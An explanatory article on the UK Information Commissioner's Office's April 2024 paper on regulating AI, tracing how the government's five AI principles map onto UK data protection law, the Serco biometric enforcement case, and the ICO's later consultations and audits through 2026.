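# "Regulating AI: the ICO's strategic approach": the UK data protection regulator's April 2024 paper

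## Why the ICO was asked for an AI strategy

"Regulating AI: the ICO's strategic approach" is a 22-page paper in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, explained how it regulates artificial intelligence and what it planned to do next. The ICO published it on 30 April 2024. Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had asked for it in February. Its subtitle on the ICO's website is "a response to the DSIT Secretary of State".

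The government asked the ICO for an AI strategy because the UK had no general AI law or AI regulator, and the government did not intend to create either for the time being. It was relying on existing regulators, but outsiders could not easily tell what those regulators were doing about AI. The April 2024 paper describes the ICO's own work.

### The regulator-led model

The UK government set out the policy in March 2023 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a policy document presented to Parliament, often ahead of legislation). In it, ministers conceded that the existing law on AI was a "complex patchwork". Businesses had told them that the lack of cross-sector rules left companies unsure of their legal position. The government decided against both a new statute and a new regulator. It thought early legislation would be too rigid for a technology changing this quickly,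 and that a new cross-sector regulator would bring "complexity and confusion" and hinder the existing expert bodies.

Instead, each existing regulator would apply the same five principles within its own remit:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, and the people responsible should keep checking them for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand how the system reaches its decisions, as far as the risk warrants.
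- Fairness: AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: at every stage of a system's life it should be clear who answers for it.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge an AI decision or outcome that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

Ministers wanted regulators to focus on what an organisation does with AI rather than on the technology itself. In the white paper's example, a chatbot that handles customer queries for an online clothes shop need not be regulated in the same way as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. For the same reason, ministers declined to write a legal definition of AI. They described it by two traits, adaptivity (a trained system can draw inferences its programmers did not foresee) and autonomy (some systems make decisions without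 ongoing human control).

The principles had no statutory force. A regulator could interpret them, publish guidance on them and consider them when using its existing powers, but it could penalise a company only under some other law. The UK government acknowledged that its approach would create no new rights and no new routes to redress "at this stage". It expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles "when parliamentary time allows", but would not do so if monitoring showed that the framework worked without one.

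Central government kept responsibility for monitoring how well the framework was working, assessing AI risks across the economy and looking for gaps between regulators' remits.

In February 2024 the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its official response to a 12-week consultation. It kept its approach and left the principles non-statutory. However, it now accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, and it made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. It promised to legislate only when confident that doing so was right. More immediately, regulators would get £10 million to build skills and tools for dealing with AI, along with new guidance on applying the principles, a steering committee and a review of gaps in their legal powers. The government acknowledged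 that some regulators were less prepared than others.

### The request

DSIT released the ministers' letters on 15 February 2024 under the title *Request for regulators to publish an update on their strategic approach*. The regulators had until 30 April to publish their updates. Recipients included the main digital regulators and others responsible for healthcare, finance, education and human rights.

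Ministers wanted each regulator to outline the steps it was taking in line with the white paper, analyse the AI risks in the sectors it oversees, and explain what it was doing about them. They also wanted each regulator to compare its current capability with what it thought it needed, and to describe its plans for the coming 12 months.

A surviving letter to Ofcom, the communications regulator, shows how specific the answers might have been. In *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications*, Donelan (2024) attached an annex of suggested contents for Ofcom's update. Under capability, she suggested listing the particular skills Ofcom lacked and, if possible, its budget for AI and the number of staff working partly or fully on it. She also wanted concrete examples of the principles in use. She could only encourage Ofcom to include these details, since it is independent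 of government, as the ICO is, and she told it that the form and substance of the update were its own to decide.

The stated purpose was to let the public see how regulators were applying the principles. The UK government also said in its February response that its review of the regulators' plans would inform its decision on whether to keep the principles non-statutory. So, intentionally or not, a regulator that wrote in April 2024 that existing law was working well was supplying evidence on whether the model needed a firmer legal basis.

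All 13 regulators named as recipients of letters produced updates, which the UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024), a DSIT page of 1 May, lists. The list includes the ICO, other bodies with an obvious stake in AI, such as the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority, and some with a less obvious one, such as the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Ministers had also asked the Office for Product Safety and Standards, part of the business department, but it is not on the list. Under a later government, Kendall and Kyle made a similar request in January 2026, in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, asking 19 regulators for plans and yearly progress reports.

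### The ICO and its remit

The ICO began in 1984 as the Data Protection Registrar and had about 1,050 staff in 2025. The Information Commissioner, appointed by the Crown, led the office and reported to Parliament. Ministers sponsored the office but did not direct its casework. Organisations that disagreed with a decision could appeal to a tribunal and then to the courts.

The ICO mainly enforces the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which the UK kept from EU law after Brexit, and the Data Protection Act 2018. It also enforces rules on electronic marketing and cookies, and handles disputes over freedom of information, the public's right to see documents that public bodies hold.

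Most of the 13 regulators oversee a sector, such as gas and electricity for Ofgem or schools and children's services for Ofsted. The ICO works across sectors because data protection law covers a type of information. Griffiths, in *Regulating AI*, quotes the ICO's explanation in the April 2024 paper that this law is "technology-neutral" and "applies to any processing of personal data". Hospitals, banks, schools and games companies all come under the ICO when they handle information about people, whether or not they use AI.

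The ICO's reach is limited to AI that involves information about people. One of the white paper's examples of low-risk AI was a system that spots superficial scratches on machinery. If that system neither uses nor produces information about a person, the ICO has nothing to enforce, however badly the system performs. Given (2024) reports in *ICO Sets Out Strategic Approach To AI* that the ICO acknowledged that many AI risks, including risks to national security and the integrity of elections, fall outside data protection law.

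The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026 (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The ICO had been a corporation sole, meaning that one office-holder had all the powers and responsibilities, whereas the Commission's executive and non-executive members decide collectively. The regulator's role, powers and independence have not changed, and "ICO" below means the regulator under either name.

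Parliament had settled that reform in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner when the paper came out, resigned in June 2026, before the handover. Civil Service World's *John Edwards resigns as information commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'* (2026) reports that he accepted he had on occasion "exercised poor judgement" and made attempts at humour that caused offence. Paul Arnold is interim chief executive, alongside seven non-executive members, and the search for a permanent chair was continuing at the handover. The barrister Karon Monaghan is leading an independent review of the regulator's culture, accountability and governance. She should report in the first quarter of 2027, according to the DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026).

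In July 2026 the Prime Minister divided the functions of DSIT, the department that had asked the ICO for its strategy, among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) shows responsibility for AI strategy going to the Cabinet Office. DCMS now sponsors the data protection regulator, so different departments handle AI strategy and data protection, the two subjects Donelan's request had combined.

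### Some data protection law

Three concepts are central to the ICO's work on AI. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This broad definition includes a name, a face in a photograph, a customer number that a company can trace back to someone, and a prediction about how likely that person is to repay a loan. "Processing" is also defined broadly and includes collecting, storing, analysing and deleting data.

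The controller is the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used, and it is responsible for that use. With AI, the controller can be hard to identify because several companies may be involved in one system. If an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, the employer is the controller for the ranking, because it decided to rank people and chose how. If the tool's supplier then keeps the CVs to train its next model for its own purposes, the supplier also becomes a controller and is responsible for the training.

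A controller must complete a written data protection impact assessment before it starts any high-risk use of personal data. In it, the controller describes the planned use, assesses whether that use is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and what it will do about them. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the controller must consult the ICO before going ahead. The employer with the CV tool would very likely need an assessment. The power to demand these assessments is useful to a regulator because they show what an organisation knew about its system, or failed to ask, before anyone complained.

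### What the paper contains

The following account of the paper's contents is based on summaries published by law firms, mainly Sidley's *ICO Publishes Its Strategic Approach to Regulating AI*, which divides the paper into five parts.

In the first part, on opportunities and risks, the ICO called AI's potential "undeniable" and listed concerns about fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, safety and security, and accountability and redress. These are close to the government's five principles, restated as risks. The ICO also claimed jurisdiction over the whole AI supply chain wherever personal data is involved, from the company that develops a model to the business that deploys it.

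In the second part, on the role of data protection law, the ICO argued that the five principles "mirror to a large extent" the statutory principles it already enforces. It also drew a political conclusion, quoted by Given, that AI risks do not call for "new, extensive, cross-cutting legislation" but for proper resourcing of existing regulators and the power to hold organisations to account. The ICO was endorsing a regulator-led model that relies on regulators like itself, and asking for funding. This doesn't make the ICO wrong, but as an existing regulator it has an interest in whether existing regulators are considered sufficient.

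The third part covers work to date: guidance, advice for companies developing AI, audits and enforcement. In it, the ICO said it had been regulating AI "for well over a decade", though the example Sidley gives, a 2014 report on big data and machine learning, was only about ten years old. The fourth part covers upcoming developments. The fifth covers collaboration, mainly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which joins the ICO with the Competition and Markets Authority, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority. The ICO had also founded a wider working group of regulators on AI in 2019. Overlap was a practical worry for everyone in the scheme. Malcolm Dowden, a data protection specialist quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ICO among UK regulators to set out strategic approach to AI*, said regulators were "having to find the limits of their sectoral remits" and work out when they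 must cooperate.

This outline covers three of the ministers' four questions well, but has no separate part on the third, capability. The paper does include some relevant information: the ICO was using AI for a customer service chatbot and to sort email, was developing a tool to find websites with unlawful cookie banners, and expected nearly all its data protection jobs to involve AI to some extent in future. This gives some indication of how the ICO expected its work to change, but little information about how many AI specialists it had or needed.

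The paper gives particular attention to four subjects: foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses), high-risk uses of AI, facial recognition and other biometrics (technologies that work from a person's bodily or behavioural traits), and children. These are separate from the three organisation-wide priorities that the ICO set itself for 2024/25, which were AI in biometric technologies, children's privacy and online tracking. Biometrics and children are on both lists, and the ICO's enforcement cases also tended to involve them. The three cases it cited, as Given points out, concerned the facial recognition company Clearview AI, the scanning of employees' faces and fingerprints at Serco Leisure and other employers, and a chatbot on the messaging app Snapchat.

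## How the paper fits the five principles to data protection law

If the five principles do "mirror to a large extent" the duties the ICO already enforces, an organisation that complies with the UK GDPR already does most of what the white paper recommended. The ICO could also penalise one that does not comply, even though the government's principles have no legal force of their own.

According to Sidley, the ICO noted in the paper that ministers did not intend to "duplicate, replace or contradict" regulators' existing statutory definitions. That wording comes from the UK government's guidance *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), in which ministers also told regulators that the principles did not supersede existing law. So where the white paper and the UK GDPR use the same word in different senses, the ICO applies the statutory sense.

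Article 5 of the UK GDPR lists the principles for processing personal data. Stephenson Harwood's *AI update* has a table showing how the ICO paired these with the five AI principles, and Oldale and Holdsworth, lawyers at TLT, identify the guidance the ICO cited for each pairing.

### Safety, security and robustness

Ministers wanted AI systems to be reliable, safe and able to withstand attack. The ICO matched this to Article 5(1)(f), which requires controllers to protect personal data against unauthorised or unlawful use and accidental loss, destruction or damage.

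AI creates some new ways to fail in that duty, and the ICO picked out two. In a membership inference attack, someone works out whether a particular person's record was in the data used to train a model. If a hospital trained the model on the records of HIV patients, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In a model inversion attack, someone who already knows a little about a person in the training data uses the model's outputs to learn more. The ICO's *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?* describes how researchers used this kind of attack to reconstruct faces from a facial recognition system. Human reviewers could match the pictures to the right people with 95% accuracy.

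Under the same guidance, developers should log every movement of personal data, delete intermediate files they no longer need and check third-party code for vulnerabilities. A company that supplies a trained model should assess whether the model contains personal data or could leak it. The company remains responsible for that risk even though its clients choose how to deploy the model, so supplier and client need to share enough information for each to make its own assessment.

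All of this protects data, which is a much narrower aim than making a system safe. Another of the ICO's examples is a model that predicts the right dose of a blood-thinning drug. An attacker could use it to infer the genetic markers of patients in the training data, which would be a data protection failure. If the model recommended a dangerous dose, the patient might suffer far more harm, but the hospital would not have broken its duty to keep personal data secure. The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) might help where a system records something false about a person, but it does not create a general duty to build systems that work.

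The ICO's remit is limited to personal data, and that limit also matters most here, because an AI system that controls pressure in a chemical plant could injure people without using any information about them.

### Appropriate transparency and explainability

Article 5(1)(a) requires controllers to use personal data transparently "in relation to the data subject" (the person the data is about). The ICO interprets this to mean that organisations must be clear, open and honest with people from the start about who they are, and how and why they use the data. Telling people only that a system was trained on their data is not enough. If a system alone makes decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan, the organisation must also explain the system's "logic". The ICO referred organisations to *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, its joint guidance with the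 Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

The transparency principle matches the transparency duty in Article 5 of the UK GDPR fairly well, but ministers also had in mind people to whom that duty is not owed. The UK government's white paper gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that malfunctions and causes harm. Its engineers need to understand the decision-making to improve it, and a regulator may need to know how the system works to decide who was responsible.

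However, the statutory duty to the people whose data is used may be stricter than the government's principle. Ministers accepted that an AI system's logic cannot always be explained intelligibly, and wanted only what was achievable with current technology. The ICO tells organisations that their explanations must be intelligible and that they cannot compromise on data protection compliance to protect commercial secrets. It also warns that some methods of explaining a model make privacy attacks on it easier, so a developer may have to reconcile the duty to explain with the security duty.

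### Fairness

Fairness is also in Article 5(1)(a). The ICO takes it to mean that organisations should use personal data only in ways people would reasonably expect, and without unjustified adverse effects on them. Whether a use is fair depends on context, including the balance of power between the organisation and the people concerned.

The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* covers fairness from the first framing of a problem to the system's retirement. It warns developers to take care in choosing what a system should predict and not to rely too much on things that are easy to measure. For example, a developer who defines a good employee as one with long unbroken service may build a tool that marks down people who took time off to raise children.

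The government's version of fairness covers organisations and markets, as well as people and decisions about them. Ministers listed equality, human rights, consumer and competition law as relevant to it, alongside data protection. If an online marketplace's algorithm unfairly demotes a rival company's products, the Competition and Markets Authority may have a case, but the ICO probably does not.

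Data protection law can also make unfairness harder to detect. Ministers acknowledged that it may be difficult to assess whether an algorithm is fair without sensitive data about the people it affects. Article 9 prohibits the use of such "special category" data, which includes ethnicity, health and religion, unless an exception applies. A developer therefore needs an exception to use applicants' ethnicity to check a hiring tool for racial bias.

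### Accountability and governance

Article 5(2) of the UK GDPR makes the controller responsible for complying with the other principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. This is close to what ministers wanted, and the ICO gave the data protection impact assessment as an example of how to demonstrate compliance. Article 35 makes an assessment compulsory in three situations that often involve AI: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them, large-scale use of special category data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The controller should ask the people affected for their views where appropriate, and should review the processing when the risk changes.

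The white paper's principle and the UK GDPR differ on who is responsible. The principle covers everyone who researches, designs, trains, deploys or otherwise uses an AI system. The UK GDPR assigns responsibility according to what an organisation does with personal data, as a controller, a joint controller or a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. A company that designs a tool but never handles personal data may have no UK GDPR duties, even if the tool's design determines what happens to people. According to Ashfords' *The ICO's strategic approach to regulating AI* (2024), the ICO said it would clarify developers' and deployers' responsibilities in its consultations on generative AI.

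### Contestability and redress

The ICO acknowledged that Article 5 has no contestability principle. It pointed instead to individuals' rights, including the right to obtain the data an organisation holds about them (the right of access) and rights concerning automated decision-making.

These rights cover only part of what ministers described, a way for anyone affected to contest a harmful AI decision or outcome. The right of access may help someone find grounds for a complaint, but it does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. The rights over automated decisions go further, but they apply only where the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and no human plays a meaningful part in it. If a bank's AI gives an applicant a low score and an employee properly reviews the file before refusing the loan, those rights do not apply, even if the score was wrong and led to the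 refusal.

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under the old article, organisations generally could not make significant decisions about people by automated means alone, subject to narrow exceptions. Now they generally can if they provide safeguards, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *Data protection and electronic privacy reform* (2026).

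The controller must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for special category data. The controller can base a significant automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent, or where the decision has a basis in contract or law and there is also a substantial public interest.

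The statutory text is now closer to the government's principle, because it gives people an express right to contest every significant decision that a controller makes solely by automated means. Under the old article, people could contest only some of these decisions, but the organisation had to fit within an exception before it could automate the decision at all. That requirement has gone, so more now depends on whether the person finds out about a bad decision, understands it and has the time to object. Even if they do object, none of the safeguards obliges the controller to change the decision.

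The scope of the right could also change, because ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The ICO has yet to settle its own interpretation. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the ICO opened a consultation on updated guidance on 31 March 2026. The 2025 Act may do more for redress through its separate rules on how organisations handle data protection complaints, which are not confined to automated decisions. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, those rules apply from 19 June 2026.

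### How much risk the ICO tolerates

How demanding these duties are in practice depends on how much risk the ICO will accept. In the paper, the ICO described data protection law as "risk-based" and said organisations must mitigate and manage risks, but "not necessarily completely" remove them. Simon, Levi and colleagues, in *The UK ICO Publishes Its Strategy on AI Governance*, a commentary from the law firm Skadden, took this as a sign that the regulator was pragmatic. They expected businesses that carried out the usual impact assessments and put safeguards in place to be free to experiment with AI.

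If a high risk remains despite the controller's safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the ICO before going ahead. If the ICO accepts the case, it must give written advice within eight weeks of receiving the request, or 14 weeks in complex cases, though it can pause this period while it waits for information. It may find the plan satisfactory, advise further safeguards, issue a warning, or limit or ban the planned use.

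The weak point is that the controller first judges whether it needs to consult the ICO. A company that underestimates the risk or overestimates its safeguards will conclude that it doesn't, and the ICO may not hear about the system until someone complains. Simon and colleagues also thought "high risk" to people's "rights and freedoms" seemed a high threshold.

They went too far, however, in taking the ICO's words to mean that it was not seeking AI's full compliance with data protection law. Some duties, such as "appropriate" security, are a matter of degree, but others are not. Under Article 6, any use of personal data is unlawful, however good the safeguards, unless at least one of the listed grounds applies, such as consent, a contract or legitimate interests.

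### What the paper left open about training

Simon and colleagues made a stronger criticism when they said the paper gave no specific answers to questions many privacy specialists were struggling with. The questions were about purpose limitation, transparency and the lawful grounds for using personal data to develop and use AI.

The difficulty is clearest with a model trained on text and pictures from the internet. Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. If someone posted family photographs on a website ten years ago, the developer of a commercial image generator has to consider whether training on them is compatible with the reason the website collected them. The developer also has to be transparent with people it has never dealt with and may be unable to contact. It needs a lawful ground too, but it can hardly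 obtain consent from everyone who appears in billions of web pages, and it has no contract with most of them. A private company therefore has to rely mainly on its legitimate interests, which requires it to show that the processing is necessary and that people's interests do not override its own.

The claim that the five principles already have counterparts in law is less useful to a developer who does not know how the law applies to the first step of building a model. The ICO responded in the paper that it was consulting on these matters. It had launched a consultation series on generative AI in January 2024, and more consultations were to follow. That was a reasonable way to handle difficult questions, but part of the mapping was still unfinished when ministers received the paper.

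Parliament has since partly addressed the purpose limitation problem. The 2025 Act inserted Article 8A, which lists what a controller must consider before reusing data for a new purpose: the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the processing, the possible consequences for people and the safeguards. Some new purposes, including scientific research under certain conditions, automatically count as compatible. The rules are tighter where the controller originally relied on consent. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* says this gives "significantly more latitude" to reuse personal data for AI training. But Article 8A does not mention AI training, and a new Article 5(3) makes clear that a compatible purpose is not by itself a lawful ground for processing.

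### The Serco Leisure case

The ICO's action against Serco Leisure, which the paper cites, relates to all five principles. Serco runs leisure centres on behalf of community trusts and local authorities. It began introducing facial recognition in May 2017 to record when employees came and went, so that it could pay them correctly. It had found that paper sign-in sheets were prone to error and that a minority of staff abused them, while others misused their ID cards. According to Bevan Brittan's *Processing biometric data*, the ICO took up the matter after one of its own employees noticed the technology at one of the centres.

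On 23 February 2024 the ICO (2024) announced nine enforcement notices against Serco Leisure, Serco Jersey and seven trusts. It had found that they unlawfully processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees (2,283, according to DLA Piper) at 38 centres. All 38 centres used facial recognition, and two also scanned fingerprints. The ICO gave the organisations three months to stop and to destroy any biometric data that the law did not require them to keep.

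Serco lost mainly because it did not show that the scans were necessary. It argued that it needed them to fulfil employment contracts, to pursue its legitimate interests and, for the Article 9 exception, to meet its obligations under employment law. Each of these grounds requires the processing to be necessary. The ICO thought ID cards or fobs would be enough. Serco had produced no evidence of widespread abuse and had not explained why it could not discipline the people responsible. DLA Piper records breaches of Articles 5(1)(a), 6 and 9.

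The ICO also found that Serco had acted unfairly. Serco had presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid, and the ICO considered that staff would probably not feel able to refuse their employer. On transparency, Serco had not clearly told staff how to object or what alternatives they had. Slaughter and May's *ICO's Serco enforcement for biometric data use* adds that employees who refused could face disciplinary action under the company's operating procedure.

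Serco had some of the documents that accountability requires, including an impact assessment. But it had not identified at the outset which employment law obligation it was relying on, and it lacked a policy document required by the Data Protection Act 2018. Bevan Brittan gives a harsher account, in which the ICO criticised Serco for not having its assessments in place before it began scanning. At 32 centres the local trust was also accountable, because it was a joint controller with Serco and could not leave the legal responsibility to its contractor.

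One employee tried to contest the system. Serco offered a conversation with a representative of the software supplier but no other way to sign in, and told the employee to keep using the system. The ICO treated this as part of the unfairness. None of the breaches it found involved the rules on automated decision-making, which suggests that the ICO can sometimes protect people's ability to object without relying on those rules.

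The two lists differ most on security. The ICO did not find that Serco had failed to keep the data secure. Edwards raised security as a reason for caution, pointing out that people cannot reset their faces as they would a password. Serco argued that face and fingerprint scans were more accurate and secure than cards, and it may have been right. The system might have done well if judged only on whether it was safe, secure and robust.

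Necessity, the point on which Serco lost, is not one of the government's five principles. The white paper covers it only indirectly, because ministers expected regulators to count compliance with the UK GDPR as part of fairness. A manager who used the five principles as a checklist could easily have asked whether the scanner was reliable, explained and properly supervised without asking whether the leisure centre needed it.

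Serco disputed the ICO's account. A spokesperson told National Technology News that staff had received the technology well, that outside lawyers had advised it was permitted, and that the ICO had known about it "for some years" before acting. If that last point is correct, the law was adequate throughout, but employees had to scan their faces for years before the ICO enforced it.

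## What the ICO promised and what it delivered

In the April 2024 paper, the ICO listed the AI work it planned for roughly the next year. It finished the generative AI consultation and the recruitment audits by the end of 2024. The rest went more slowly, and some of it seems to have stalled.

| Planned in April 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consultation series on generative AI | The ICO published its conclusions in December 2024 |
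| Seeking views on biometric classification | No final guidance appears to have followed |
| Consulting on updated AI guidance by spring 2025 | Consultation on the automated decision-making guidance opened on 31 March 2026 |
| Audits of AI recruitment tools | The ICO published its findings in November 2024 |
| Audits of age-assurance providers | No comparable report appears to have followed |
| New regulatory sandbox projects | The service continues, and the ICO plans a streamlined version |

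The ICO has since taken on a statutory code of practice, the supervision of large AI developers and work on AI agents.

### The generative AI consultation

The ICO began this series in January 2024 to settle some of the questions about training that Simon and colleagues found unanswered in the paper. It published its provisional view on one topic at a time and invited comments. The first topic was the lawful basis for training models on web-scraped data, which software copies in bulk from websites. The ICO then covered purpose limitation in February, the accuracy of training data and outputs in April, individuals' rights in May and, in August, which companies in the supply chain are controllers.

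The ICO received 192 responses from organisations and 22 from members of the public, according to its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024). Responses fell from 93 on the first topic to 17 on the last. The creative industries were the largest group on each of the first four topics. In December 2024 the ICO kept its positions on three topics and changed them on two.

The first change concerned web scraping. The ICO had already ruled out five of the six lawful grounds, leaving only legitimate interests, which a developer cannot rely on unless it needs the data. In January the ICO thought most generative AI training probably did need scraped data. Developers agreed, arguing that no other source supplied enough data or variety. But other respondents pointed out that publishers can collect personal data directly from people and license it openly. The ICO now expects a developer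 to explain why it can't use a source like that.

Developers also find it harder to show that people's interests do not override their own. Most people don't know that a company has scraped their data, so they cannot object or ask for its deletion. The ICO had asked for evidence of safeguards that might make up for this, and received little that it could verify. It concluded that developers who are not open enough for people to exercise their rights "are likely to struggle" with this part of the test. Developers also need evidence that their innovation benefits society, and should weigh the benefits against harms such as a fashion model losing work to an AI-generated copy of her.

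The second change concerned people's rights to see, correct or delete their data. Deleting one person's data from a trained model is harder than deleting a row from a database. Developers told the ICO that retraining a model to do this was impractical, and proposed filters that stop the model from displaying the data. Civil society groups replied that if developers could not uphold these rights, their models were unlawful and they should retrain them.

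The ICO did not go that far, but it doubted that filters were enough, because the data stays in the model. It told developers to build in ways of protecting people's rights from the start. It also warned them against applying Article 11 of the UK GDPR too broadly. That article relieves controllers of some duties when they cannot identify the person concerned, but a developer must show that it cannot do so and let the person supply more information. The ICO said that processing without effective tools for handling requests "may be unlawful".

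The three positions the ICO kept also went against some of what developers wanted. The ICO held that training a model and building a product on it are separate purposes, so a company needs to justify each. It also held that how accurate a model must be depends on its use, so a tool that suggests story ideas can be less accurate than one people consult for facts. Finally, it held that a developer that sells access to a model while keeping control of it is probably a joint controller with the business using it. Developers had argued that they were usually only processors at this stage.

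Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025) found no drastic change of direction. That is a fair reading of the law, but the ICO was now asking developers for much more proof. The ICO's blog post *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024) also reported "a serious lack of transparency" about training data. The ICO did not decide whether any particular developer had trained its models lawfully.

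### The recruitment audits

A consensual audit is an inspection that the organisation agrees to. Simon and colleagues explain that the ICO looks for high-risk businesses, using signs such as reported breaches, complaints and press coverage. For the recruitment audits, its staff read policies, interviewed privacy and technical employees, and examined design documents. Each company then received its own report with recommendations.

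These audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024, so they were almost over when the ICO listed them in the paper. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) covers tools that find potential candidates, screen applications or help select people, for instance by predicting personality from a video interview. The ICO left out generative AI and biometric tools such as emotion detection.

Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, the traits covered by discrimination law. Others guessed a person's gender or ethnicity, sometimes from just a name. The ICO considered such guesses too inaccurate even for checking a tool for bias. Companies often made them without a lawful basis or the candidate's knowledge. Some companies had also scraped data from millions of social media and job networking profiles to build databases of people recruiters could advertise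 vacancies to.

Several suppliers had wrongly classed themselves as processors, and some tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters. The ICO reminded them that a supplier is a controller if it uses candidates' data to develop a model for all its clients. It also told companies that a tool isn't necessarily fair just because its predictions are better than random. Some suppliers did much better, either giving each recruiter a separate model that avoided collecting unnecessary data or publishing detailed explanations of how their AI worked.

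The auditors issued 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. Companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and 3% in part. In its press release of 6 November, the ICO (2024) said it had confirmed that the companies had carried out the recommended actions. But one company said in the same release that it was still "actively working to implement" the actions recommended to it, and the full report mentions follow-up only with certain organisations where significant problems remained. The work was probably less complete than the press release suggests.

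The ICO found unlawful processing here, as it had at Serco Leisure, but it issued enforcement notices to Serco and gave these companies advice. It treated them differently because few companies would volunteer for an audit that was likely to end in a penalty. Through the audits, the ICO learned about tools that job applicants had no means of inspecting. But the ICO did not name the companies in its report, so applicants can't tell from it which tools had the faults.

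The other audits under way in April 2024 covered companies that use AI to estimate or verify people's ages. The ICO does not appear to have published a similar report on them, although children's privacy was one of its priorities that year.

### Biometric classification and the sandbox

Biometric recognition identifies a person, as Serco's scanners did, while biometric classification infers something about them, such as their mood or ethnicity, from their body or behaviour. The ICO published guidance on recognition in February 2024, and in March it promised on its website to call for evidence on classification that year. Guidance was to follow by the end of 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *Who's who*.

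The promised work was still unfinished after June 2025, according to BABL AI's *ICO Unveils Guidance on Lawful Biometric Recognition*. The ICO seems to have removed the promise from a later version of its 2023 consultation notice. It was still concerned about the technology, however, and said in its *Artificial intelligence and biometrics strategy* that systems making "speculative inferences" about people's intentions or emotions demanded careful scrutiny.

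The plan for new sandbox projects was too general to clearly succeed or fail. In the regulatory sandbox, the ICO advises a company on data protection as it develops a new product, and sees the technology early. The ICO has invited companies working on AI agents to take part, and now wants a streamlined version of the service. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) reported that the ICO considers a statutory sandbox feasible.

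### Guidance that waited for a law

The ICO had planned to consult in spring 2025 on updating two sets of guidance, one on AI and data protection and the other on automated decision-making and profiling. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO explains its strategic approach to AI*, the update was meant to reflect the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then before Parliament.

Less than a month after the paper came out, the government called a general election and the bill lapsed. The next government introduced a replacement, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025. By then the ICO had missed its spring date, though with good reason, since guidance on the old law would soon have been outdated.

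The later delay is harder to excuse. According to Baker Botts' *ICO's new AI biometrics strategy*, the ICO set itself a new target of autumn 2025. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026), issued in March, still promised a draft on automated decision-making "in the coming months", and the ICO opened that consultation at the end of the month. The new rules on automated decisions had been fully in force since 5 February, so organisations had to follow them for nearly eight weeks before they could read even a draft of the updated guidance.

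That covers only one of the two sets. In December 2024 the ICO said it would also add its positions on generative AI to its guidance on AI and data protection, but it does not appear to have opened a consultation on that update.

### The 2025 strategy and the code of practice

The ICO replaced much of its earlier programme with an AI and biometrics strategy on 5 June 2025. Computer Weekly's *UK ICO publishes AI and biometrics strategy* identifies automated decision-making and police facial recognition as the strategy's main concerns. In its launch statement, *People must trust their data is protected in the age of AI* (2025), the ICO promised that over the next year it would consult on the automated decision-making guidance, work on a statutory code of practice, and produce a report on AI agents. A&O Shearman's *UK Information Commissioner's Office launches AI and biometrics strategy* says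 that the ICO planned formal audits only for police forces.

The code may be the most important of these. It will cover AI and automated decision-making, including transparency, bias and people's rights. As a statutory code, it will have more weight than ordinary guidance, which gives the ICO's opinion of what the law requires. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, courts and the ICO must take a statutory code into account where it is relevant, although breaching it does not in itself make anyone liable.

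The ICO was also among the 19 regulators that ministers asked for AI plans in January 2026. According to *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), by DSIT and the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), these regulators work in sectors where AI has "the most potential". In 2024 ministers had included questions about risks and the regulators' own capability, but this time they mainly asked how regulators would help organisations adopt AI safely. The new request also added yearly progress reports. These are useful because ministers asked for only one update in 2024, and outsiders have had to piece together what became of the plans.

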